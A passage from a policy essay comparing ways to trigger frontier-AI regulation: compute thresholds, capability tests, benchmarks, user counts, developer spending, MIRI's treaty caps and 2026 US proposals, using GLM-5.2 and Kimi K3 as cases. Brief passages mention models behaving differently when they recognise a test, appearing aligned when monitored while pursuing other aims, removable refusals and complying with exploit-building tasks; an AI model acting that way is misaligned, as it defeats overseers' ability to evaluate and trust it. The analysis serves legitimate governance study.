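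CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest that scientific knowledge has spread. On GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and a little below GPT-5.5's 96%. On a test built from science olympiad problems, it scored 75%, against 79% for GPT-5.5 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. Answering exam questions is very different from growing a pathogen, but a model that couldn't answer them would be little help to someone trying to grow one.

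CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. The test didn't measure whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit step by step. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, so misuse is at least as easy as these results suggest.

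None of these evaluations tested whether an open-weight model helps a novice carry out laboratory work with a dangerous organism, which is what a regulator would most like to know before the weights are public. GLM-5.2 probably falls below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so its developer would have no duty to run that test.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner responds to evidence like this by arguing that even a short lag is useful because it gives society an adaptation buffer, or time to prepare. AISI makes nearly the same argument about hacking, calling the lag "preparation time" in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equivalent models without safeguards.

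The length of the buffer depends on who the attacker is. A criminal group that can rent servers can use a near-frontier model as soon as somebody publishes one, which is four to seven months after the leaders, based on the 2026 figures. Someone relying on a home computer has to wait longer. Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter, far more than any gaming chip can hold. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

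The main dispute is whether a few months are enough. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is optimistic. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes his view that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can, and he thinks developers shouldn't publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

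Both can be right about different defenders. A company that makes browsers can use a strong model to find flaws, fix them and push the update to millions of machines within weeks. A hospital, by contrast, has to schedule downtime, test its old equipment and find the staff. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment also suggests that publishing a fix shows attackers where to look.

Even less adaptation to biological risks is possible in so short a time. Four months may be enough to tighten screening of DNA orders if the companies and software are already in place, but not to develop a vaccine or pass a law that makes screening compulsory. For such risks, the buffer is useful mainly to governments that began preparing before the dangerous model appeared.

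The buffer also begins only when someone outside the company learns about the new ability. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, while competitors may be working towards the same ability. California requires large developers to send regular summaries of the risks from internal models, which could give earlier notice. This is an argument for thresholds, because a law can require a warning that a company might otherwise delay. But the testing and reporting duties are more valuable than the duty to protect the weights, since developments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that followers can often catch up in general ability without stealing them.

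### Released weights and developers abroad

The American state laws don't reach these models. No open-weight model in the table with a known figure is above 10^26, and Kimi K3 would have needed an implausible amount of training text to exceed it. Even if Z.ai had trained a model above 10^26, its revenue would be too low to bring the full duties, which require $500 million. CAISI reports that the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and doubling that in 2026, as it had each year since 2022, would still leave it well under the threshold. Investors nonetheless valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026. Z.ai, which made what was probably the best open-weight model of June 2026, is a real case of the earlier example of a start-up with an expensive model and few sales.

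The European Union is better placed, because its presumption applies at a lower compute threshold and its duties cover any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. If Kimi K3 is above 10^25, Moonshot has to notify the Commission and assess the model's systemic risks, and the open-source exemption doesn't remove those duties. Chinese companies were among those that answered the AI Office's first requests for information, so the Commission has some influence abroad. Fines would be harder to enforce. For Z.ai, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $3 million, so the maximum fine would be the fixed €15 million, which would be hard to collect from a company with few assets in Europe. An order to withdraw the model wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

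A regulator can therefore change the outcome only in the weeks before the weights are published. That period was short for Kimi K3. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment on 23 July, but they ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They reported that K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive operations, and Moonshot released the weights anyway.

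Neither government needed a compute threshold to test K3, but a threshold that covered it could have obliged Moonshot to test the model itself, start earlier and explain how it had reduced the risks it found. In Europe, a developer with those duties must also notify the regulator before training ends, which would have given the regulator months instead of days. This depends on the developer notifying truthfully and on the model being above the threshold, and it is uncertain whether DeepSeek V4-Pro is.

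After an open-weight model is released, regulators have to turn to the companies that run or build on it, which are easy to find. Fortune reports that Cursor, an American coding-software company, used Kimi to help build its own agent, and that Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its first model. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an analyst named Chan says Chinese developers benefit because American hosting companies supply the computing capacity they lack. Governments could require these hosts to check for misuse, but current compute thresholds put duties on developers. A company that only hosts someone else's model, or adapts it with little compute, normally has none of these duties.

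American federal policy has the same gap. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework, under which the government reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, doesn't yet cover open-source ones. A rule for hosts would reach businesses and less careful criminals, but not groups that run the model on their own machines, who have the strongest reason to avoid being watched.

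## Triggers based on the model: tests, users, data and a moving line

A legislator who wants to cover efficient models such as GLM-5.2 can measure something other than training compute, or draw the compute line differently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert working group that California consulted after the SB 1047 veto, sorts triggers into four kinds. Developer-level triggers measure the company, for example by its number of employees. Cost-level triggers measure what went into the model, such as money or compute. Model-level triggers measure what the finished model can do, and impact-level triggers measure its effects on the world, for example by its number of commercial users.

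All four triggers have precedents in other fields. American workplace-safety rules excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records, and a chemical plant needs one type of air-pollution permit if it can emit 100 tons a year. Laboratories check that children's products contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead. The European Union uses an impact-level trigger when it classes platforms with 45 million monthly users as very large.

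Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to choose a trigger that fits the law's aim. For a law against misuse, that would be what models can do, and for a law about society's dependence on AI, it would be who uses them. The practical questions that follow are when the trigger's value becomes known, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. An earlier New York rule on AI let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, a weakness compute thresholds share, and many didn't comply.

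They conclude that compute "should not be used alone". They give the familiar reasons, including better algorithms and distillation, and add that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need vastly different amounts of compute. If legislators use compute at all, they think it may work best as an easy first filter. Some commenters on their draft wanted a stronger rejection and others called compute thresholds necessary, but everyone who commented on the subject accepted that the flaws are serious.

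### Tests of dangerous capability

A capability threshold attaches duties to any model that can do a specified thing, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes this from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues consider a risk threshold the ideal test in theory but think estimates of AI risk are still far too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

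Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 increase in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. If ten groups a year attempt one, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, a model could double each group's chance before it reached the limit. If a hundred groups attempt one, the model could raise each group's chance by only a tenth. Nobody knows how many such groups exist, so the threshold for the model is uncertain too.

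Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. Most large developers already have capability thresholds. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in nine of twelve published company policies. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

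Legislators have also adopted capability thresholds, but they still use compute to determine which companies must do the testing. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they define and assess these thresholds. The European code of practice commits its signatories to setting risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

Replacing compute with capability as the trigger would mean testing models before anyone knows which ones need it. This is affordable for hacking. AISI estimates that one run of GLM-5.2 on AISI's simulated company network costs $46, so ten attempts would cost $460 in computation. Biology is harder, because the most informative tests measure how much better novices do with a model than without it. A government could screen every significant new model for hacking ability, but it would need some other measure to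 choose the few that go through biology trials.

Capability test results also come late. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the main reason for using FLOP, although MIRI would ideally limit capabilities directly. A developer can't know that its model has crossed a capability threshold until the model is at least partly trained, and MIRI worries that a sufficiently dangerous AI may be impossible to contain by then. For misuse of an open-weight model, the test can come a little later, since the developer can still keep the weights private after a bad result. A capability test can therefore justify stopping a release, but it can't show before the training run starts that the developer needs to secure its computers.

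Tests can also understate what a model can do. Testers may not find the right prompts or tools, and a developer that would rather the law didn't apply to its model has little reason to search hard for them. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make the result poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR notes that some company policies include evaluations for models that appear to share their developers' aims when monitored while secretly pursuing others. Seven of the twelve policies commit the company to trying to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, but outsiders would find that effort hard to verify.

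For open-weight models, though, outsiders can check capability much more easily than compute. Nobody outside Z.ai can calculate GLM-5.2's FLOP count with confidence, but AISI and CAISI could measure its abilities, because anyone can download it.

### The classified test in the June 2026 order

The United States now has a federal scheme that selects models by capability. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order contains no FLOP figure or revenue test. It gave several departments and agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to settle how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials.

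Developers may ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence, so it does not require developers to ask.

In principle, this trigger could reach any model that is good enough at hacking, including one trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It would miss a model that is dangerous only in biology. Its practical effect is harder to establish because the White House finished the framework in August and kept it private. The Next Web reported that the threshold itself is classified and that officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026)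 listed which models it covers as still unclear.

Press reports suggest that the government added a filter that is not in the order. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption for open models in August. Sources in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* expected the review to cover only top-tier products from American developers. If so, the scheme tests for hacking ability but first excludes the Chinese open-weight models that are closest to the frontier in that ability. A voluntary review that depends on 30 days of early access would do little about foreign developers anyway, but the exemption also excludes American companies that plan to publish their weights.

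Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might show adversaries what the government can do. Semafor's commentator adds that the science is too young to certify a model as safe, and that the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that companies can't work out their obligations from a threshold they can't see. She points out that export controls have long used public figures, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She also questions how voluntary the process is, because while officials were writing the framework, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days.

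### General benchmark scores

A simpler model-level trigger would be a score on a public test of general ability. Anyone with access to a model can measure its score, and the trigger would cover efficient models that a compute threshold misses. For example, Kimi K2.5 matches Grok 4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, though Grok 4 was trained with far more compute.

Any fixed test soon stops distinguishing the leading models from the rest. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, so a legislator in 2024 might well have thought 90% a safe threshold. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had all scored above that. The threshold would still separate these models from those of 2024, but it could no longer separate the newest models from other good ones.

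Whether that matters depends on the law's purpose. If a 90% score really marked the point at which a model can help with a chemical weapon, it wouldn't matter how many models had passed it, because each would be equally dangerous. In Toner's terms, saturation ruins a benchmark for a frontier target but not for a fixed-capability target. The more serious problem for a fixed target is that a model, unlike a toy being tested for lead, can be trained to pass the test, so its score may stop reflecting its ability. GLM-5.2 came close to GPT-5.5 on public programming problems but fell far behind on CAISI's unpublished ones.

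An index that keeps adding harder tests avoids saturation, but it makes legal coverage depend on a private institute's choice of tests. Measurement error is also a problem, since a line at 148 on Epoch's index would cover Kimi K2.5 and exempt Grok 4 even though the difference between their scores is well within the margin of error. A developer near the line could also avoid coverage by delaying a little post-training until after the test. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act treats benchmarks as one consideration among several, and a general score probably can't justify a larger role.

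### Reach

Impact-level triggers count users, customers or downloads. They suit harms that grow as more people depend on a model, as when one model screens job applicants for thousands of employers or decides who receives benefits. A widely used model can do a lot of this harm even if it was trained with little compute.

The number of users becomes known only after release. This is tolerable for a hosted model, because the company can add safeguards when the model passes the limit, and its customer records give a fairly good count. The developer of an open-weight model has neither advantage. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how any company with servers can offer such a model, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists like Together AI and Fireworks, while other people run it on their own machines. The developer sees none of this use. Bommasani and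 colleagues accept that, for open models, someone other than the developer would have to monitor the market.

Download counts are a poor substitute for the number of users. A hosting company may download the weights once and serve a million people, and a software team's automatic tests may download the same file every hour. People also publish modified copies under other names, so the original model's count leaves those copies out.

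The number of users is also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse. A group planning an attack with a toxin needs only one copy of a model, so the group is just as dangerous if nobody else uses it. A threshold based on users would cover a popular homework assistant long before an obscure model with expert knowledge of viruses.

### Domain lines

The Biden order based one trigger partly on training data, setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This trigger could cover specialised tools that use too little compute to pass a threshold for general models.

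A domain line keeps the main advantages of compute, because the developer knows both the planned FLOP and the planned data before training. It also requires classifying the data, which is easy for a pure protein model and hard for a mixed one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and spends 49% of it on biological sequences. That model is not covered, although it used about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP on biology. A smaller model trained only on biology with 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP is covered. Counting only the operations spent on biological sequences would remove this loophole but require more bookkeeping.

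Even a well-drafted threshold doesn't identify which biological models are dangerous. It treats a model that predicts the shape of plant enzymes the same as one trained on viruses that infect people. Hooker gives the example of xTrimoPGLM, which was above the threshold but apparently not much riskier than earlier models. A domain-specific threshold also doesn't cover a general model that has learned biology from textbooks and papers.

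A domain-specific threshold is the only alternative to a general compute threshold that directly targets the specialised tools Newsom mentioned in his veto. The American state laws and the European presumption do not replace it, because they cover only general models.

### A line relative to the largest run

A legislator could define the threshold as a share of the largest training run to date, say a tenth. The threshold would then rise as leading developers used more compute, and models that had fallen far behind would no longer be covered, without anyone amending the law. Europe would no longer have to treat a competent but dated model as a systemic risk.

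Setting the line requires knowing the size of the largest run, however. Grok 4's is the largest with a published estimate, and a line at one-tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25. If the informal guesses for newer closed models are right, the line would be at least 10^26. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence, but it would still have to announce the line in advance so that developers could plan their runs.

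The compute one company uses would also determine its rivals' duties. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just above a tenth of Grok 4's total. Had xAI used 40% more compute on Grok 4, GPT-5 would have fallen below the threshold, even though GPT-5 itself would be unchanged and scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index.

Moving the line in this way makes the law rely more heavily on the assumption that the largest training runs are the most dangerous. Each time a rival trains a bigger model, a developer that uses compute efficiently can more easily stay below the line, even if its own models are becoming more dangerous.

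### Falling lines and MIRI's treaty

A threshold that falls as algorithms become more efficient tracks a fixed level of danger much better than a fixed one, but it soon covers many ordinary models, and no schedule can anticipate sudden jumps in progress. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that any fixed number will become obsolete, so legislators should make definitions quick and easy to update. This is a reason to give an agency the power to change the threshold, as SB 1047 would have done, instead of writing a yearly reduction into the law.

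MIRI proposes a much lower limit. Its treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building an AI far beyond human ability until it could be done safely. The limits, which MIRI repeats in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), are

- no training run above 10^24 FLOP;
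- no post-training above 10^23 FLOP;
- advance approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

People could keep using models that existed before the agreement. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and describes the 10^24 threshold as a gamble that more would be needed. It set the threshold well below today's frontier because it thinks governments should be cautious when they can't tell where the danger begins.

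A fixed cap weakens as methods improve, so the treaty would also restrict research into better methods, and monitors would probably check that approved runs used only algorithms from before the agreement. The cap would still weaken before the treaty took effect, which MIRI imagines would be one to two years after the proposal. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of the proposal. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, are in that range, so the cap would probably still allow new models about as capable as those.

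The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about six times the limit on post-training, so a developer could not legally give an existing open-weight model that much reinforcement learning.

Enforcement gets harder as the compute thresholds fall. The treaty covers clusters with computing power equal to 16 or more NVIDIA H100 chips. MIRI calculates that 16 of these chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. By the same arithmetic, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably.

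MIRI's proposal would ban new models of a kind that businesses now use every day, while the other triggers in this section decide who has to test and report. Only someone who takes the danger of superintelligence very seriously will accept such a ban. MIRI relies on compute limits more heavily than any legislature has, but it doesn't assume that the danger is confined to the largest runs. It would set its limit so low because smaller runs might also be dangerous.

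### Compute first, then tests

Koessler and colleagues would first filter models by compute and then use capability tests to decide which precautions a model needs. LawAI also prefers combining compute with other measures over tests of the developer. De Mooy similarly suggests that the American review begin with a public screen based on compute or capability, which officials would keep up to date, followed by classified tests.

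If a model is tested only after it exceeds the compute threshold, even good tests can only exempt models from duties. To cover a small dangerous model, the law has to lower the threshold or provide another way to include it, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations.

Lowering the first threshold is practical if the duties it triggers are very light. A developer that trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP might have to notify the regulator and run a short set of automated tests before releasing it. Full evaluation, security and reporting duties would follow only if the test results were bad or the model also exceeded 10^25. The number of models is manageable. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, about 48 new models pass 10^25 in 2028, and the count for a threshold ten times lower reaches the same level roughly two years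 earlier. That would mean about one new model a week above 10^24 in 2026, though the forecast probably misses some obscure ones.

Automated hacking tests for one model a week would take little computation, but they need competent staff, and the European AI Office began enforcement with only a small evaluation unit. Cheap question-and-answer tests could also identify the models that need a full biology trial. Regulators would still depend on developers to notify them truthfully, and a developer could still make its model look weaker than it is. If the model is open-weight, a regulator can detect this by testing the published version, but by then it can only penalize the developer.

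### GLM-5.2 under each trigger

GLM-5.2 is a good test case because its training probably used little compute by frontier standards and both AISI and CAISI have examined it. If Z.ai trained it on about as much text as Epoch AI's estimate implies for GLM-4.7, its training compute totals roughly 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The rules in the table are illustrations, apart from MIRI's cap and the thresholds from Annex XIII and the Biden order.

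| Trigger | Rule | Result for GLM-5.2 | When known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability, strict | Completes AISI's simulated network attack | Not covered; stalled at about step 11 of 32 | After training |
| Dangerous capability, looser | Matches Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks | Covered, roughly | After training |
| General benchmark | 90% on GPQA Diamond | Covered, with 91% | After training |
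| Reach | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Unknown | After release |
| Domain | Over 10^23 FLOP, mainly on biological sequences | Not covered | Before training |
| Relative line | A tenth of Grok 4's compute | Not covered | Before training, if the regulator announces the line |
| Falling line | 10^25 at the end of 2023, then a third as much each year | Covered; the line was about 6 × 10^23 by June 2026 | Before training |
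| MIRI's cap | 10^24 FLOP | A new run of this size would be illegal | Before training |
| Compute, then tests | Over 10^25, then evaluation | Probably never tested | Before training |
| Light screening | Over 10^24, then a short hacking test | Tested; full duties depend on the pass mark | Before release |

The two capability rows show opposite results for the same ability, so choosing to test for hacking still leaves the larger decision of where to set the mark. The stricter rule would not have applied until a month later, when Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A legislator who thinks one success in ten is already too many has to set the mark below complete success, and the law will then cover models that can't yet complete the attack.

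The rules in the table differ just as sharply in timing. AISI published its hacking results in July, after Z.ai had released the weights and could no longer recall them. Z.ai could have run similar tests itself in the spring. Of the rules that cover GLM-5.2, it would have known beforehand that it had to run them only under the falling line and the light screening rule, both of which count FLOP.

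## Triggers based on the developer: revenue, research spending and the federal dispute of 2026

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on frontier AI cover large companies instead of particular models or uses, with a developer's research budget as the trigger. Managers know this budget before a training run starts, just as they know the planned FLOP count. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, shortly before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

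Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another sum or count only spending on compute.

### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use rough proxies, but they think training compute has become a bad one. They cite o1-mini, a much smaller version of OpenAI's o1 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

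They also list problems with counting compute that get harder as methods change. A failed run that restarts from an earlier checkpoint repeats some of its computation, and a law has to specify whether to count it twice. If models keep learning after release, it becomes harder to separate training from use. The hardest case is automated research. Suppose a covered model discovers a far more efficient architecture, and the developer uses it to train a strong new model with little compute. The law could cover the new model because of where its design came from, but it would then need a rule for the next model, and for designs that people and models developed together.

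A law that regulates models one at a time would miss dangers that don't come from any single model. A foreign state might steal a poorly guarded algorithmic secret from a company, or an employee might sabotage the company's internal safety systems. A company might also own a very capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weak model trained on restricted data about pathogens. Each could be fairly safe alone, but the combination might not be.

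Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, since a flaw in one model can spread when the company uses that model to train others or to watch for intruders. Regulators approve each drug because it stays the same from year to year and doesn't become riskier after it ships, but they supervise the bank itself because its products change constantly and depend on how well it is run.

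Company-wide duties also remove the need to define what counts as a new model. Under a rule tied to models, lawyers have to decide whether a fine-tuned or recombined version counts as a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require each covered company to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or runs. The company would also have to report any major decision it makes between those reports, whatever it calls that decision.

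The state laws use company size only to excuse smaller developers of large models from most duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan want size to trigger the duties, which would extend to everything the company does with advanced AI.

### From large runs to large firms

The proposal keeps the view that risk is concentrated at the frontier, but assumes it sits with the largest research budgets rather than the largest training runs. This better describes where risk first appears, since it fits cases like GPT-5, which probably outperformed GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run.

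The claim about firms still depends on advanced AI being expensive. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* points out that ever larger pre-training runs made the field centralised and fairly easy to monitor, because scaling needs scarce chips and energy that regulators can track. If advanced AI stops being expensive, a spending trigger also becomes less effective, though somewhat later than a compute threshold does.

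Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a rule for the biggest firms won't be adequate if models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons, though they believe it will still be necessary because the newest systems will carry risks of their own. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for the systems behind the frontier. They mention a separate framework for the firms behind the frontier, if there are few enough of them, but don't expect the number to stay that small. Restrictions on owning and using strong models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They are most confident in heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure.

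They wrote this in July 2025 as a concern about the future, and by the summer of 2026 it was fairly accurate, at least for hacking. By DeepSeek's cost estimate, $1 billion would pay for nearly 180 training runs like V3's. At Heim and Koessler's price, it would buy about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the largest training run with a published estimate. So a company with a $900 million budget could, on paper, train a model with more compute than Grok 4 without becoming a covered developer. In practice, a laboratory training at that scale would also pay for staff and many experiments, and would probably cross the $1 billion threshold.

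A revenue test also works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its weights away earns little from them. Even if Z.ai's revenue keeps doubling every year, it won't pass $500 million until 2028, years after GLM-5.2 became one of the best models anyone could download. A spending test is better here, since Meta had to pay for Llama's development whether or not anyone paid to use it.

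Ball and Ramakrishnan worry less about evasion. A company could split its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion, but American courts and regulators have long been able to treat connected companies as one, for instance in banking and labour law. The split would also be obvious, because only five to ten American firms are near the frontier.

Even a company that reports its research spending honestly would have to decide which costs to include. Many developers use the same data centres to train models and to serve customers, so they have to split the cost between the two uses. A law based on spending would need accounting rules for this, just as a compute threshold needs rules for counting compute.

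Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect legislators to update a spending threshold much less often than a compute threshold, but rapid growth in spending makes this less certain. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that a leading developer's spending on training grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a smaller developer's budget would go from $100 million to $1 billion in under two years, and a legislature that wanted to cover only the leaders would have to raise the threshold.

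### Three federal proposals

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but members and companies have proposed several. The simplest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's size. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying such a system. The department could propose a new definition of covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress approved. The bill is as rigid as the state laws, and it would also subject a small company to every duty as soon as it trained one large model.

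In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers based on their revenue and resources. A resources test can in principle cover a wealthy laboratory that sells very little, such as the start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $140 million training run.

Anthropic (2026) had published its own scheme in June, the *Advanced AI Framework*, which combines both kinds of test. A developer is covered if it

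- develops AI models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train; and
- either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation and have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. Its framework concedes that "the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall" over time, and says it may then make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities. The framework's compute figure is explicitly provisional, unlike the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

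Most of a covered developer's duties would apply to the company as a whole. Every six months, the developer would publish a risk report on all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally, including those trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. This is close to a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as a sensible intermediate step, in which a model helps to trigger the law but the duties apply to the company.

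The table applies three of these tests to four developers, two of them imaginary variations on the earlier examples.

| Developer | Hawley–Blumenthal: over 10^26 FLOP | Ball and Ramakrishnan: over $1 billion in research | Anthropic: over 10^25 FLOP and a financial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue, one run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP for $140 million | Covered | Not covered, unless other research takes it past $1 billion | Not covered, unless other research takes it past $1 billion |
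| Laboratory with little revenue, $3 billion a year for research, best model 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Company with $5 billion in AI revenue, $800 million for research, best model 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Z.ai in mid-2026, with GLM-5.2 | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

Anthropic's test works best for the third developer, which trains efficiently and would have no duties under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill or the state laws. None of the tests covers Z.ai, but the second half of Anthropic's framework proposes public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out, "wherever the capability originates". Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, Anthropic relies on resilience to address the danger that its developer test leaves out.

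### Sacks and the 10^25 figure

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. By the next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had attacked it in a post on X headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post. Sacks accepts that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but says that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

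Sacks had been making a broader charge for a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, called the attack perplexing and said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

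Sacks is right that 10^25 is no longer the frontier. Grok 4 used fifty times as much compute, and Kumar and Manning forecast about 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026. A bill that used only this threshold would cover far more companies than the leading ones.

Whether the bill would reach start-ups depends on the financial tests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes these tests as part of the framework. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, but it is uncertain whether the draft kept the tests unchanged. If it did, most of the objection is answered, because few people would call a company large enough to meet them a start-up. A company could train a model with 10^25 FLOP, or ten times that, and still have no duties until its AI revenue passed $500 million or its research budget passed $1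 billion.

Sacks has a better argument when he says "eventually". Computation gets cheaper, so a run of 10^25 FLOP will become a minor expense for an ordinary software company. The financial test would then decide almost alone which developers are covered, and $500 million in AI revenue may be unremarkable once most software includes AI. The wording could also affect companies that build on other people's models. If a software firm with $600 million in AI revenue fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B, it uses almost no compute itself, but the finished model arguably required more than 10^25 FLOP. A bill could avoid this by setting a minimum share of compute for modifications, as the European Commission did, and the yearly review could raise the revenue figure.

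Raising the compute figure to 10^26 would be a worse remedy. The financial tests already exempt small developers, so the compute figure only has to separate large companies that train strong general models from those that don't. At 10^26, a large company could train a model like GPT-5, which probably took about two thirds of that compute, and still be exempt.

Sacks's idea of the frontier is much narrower than the one in any of these bills. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes a 13 September post in which he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier." He said the two companies had a duopoly and could slow down without anyone's permission, since the risk of being sued over a damaging cyberattack already gave them a reason to be careful. He also objected to evaluators who would "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier".

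This is the frontier-concentration view, with the risk, if there is any, confined to two firms. It is hard to reconcile with events before and after the post. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Lambert ranked it third in the world. In November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan news site Freedom Bunker, Google released Gemini 4 Neon and said that it ranked first on an index of coding agents. The liability that Sacks appeals to might also restrain a company with customers and assets in the United States, but it would do little about a foreign laboratory that has neither and publishes its weights.

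### Critics who found the draft too weak

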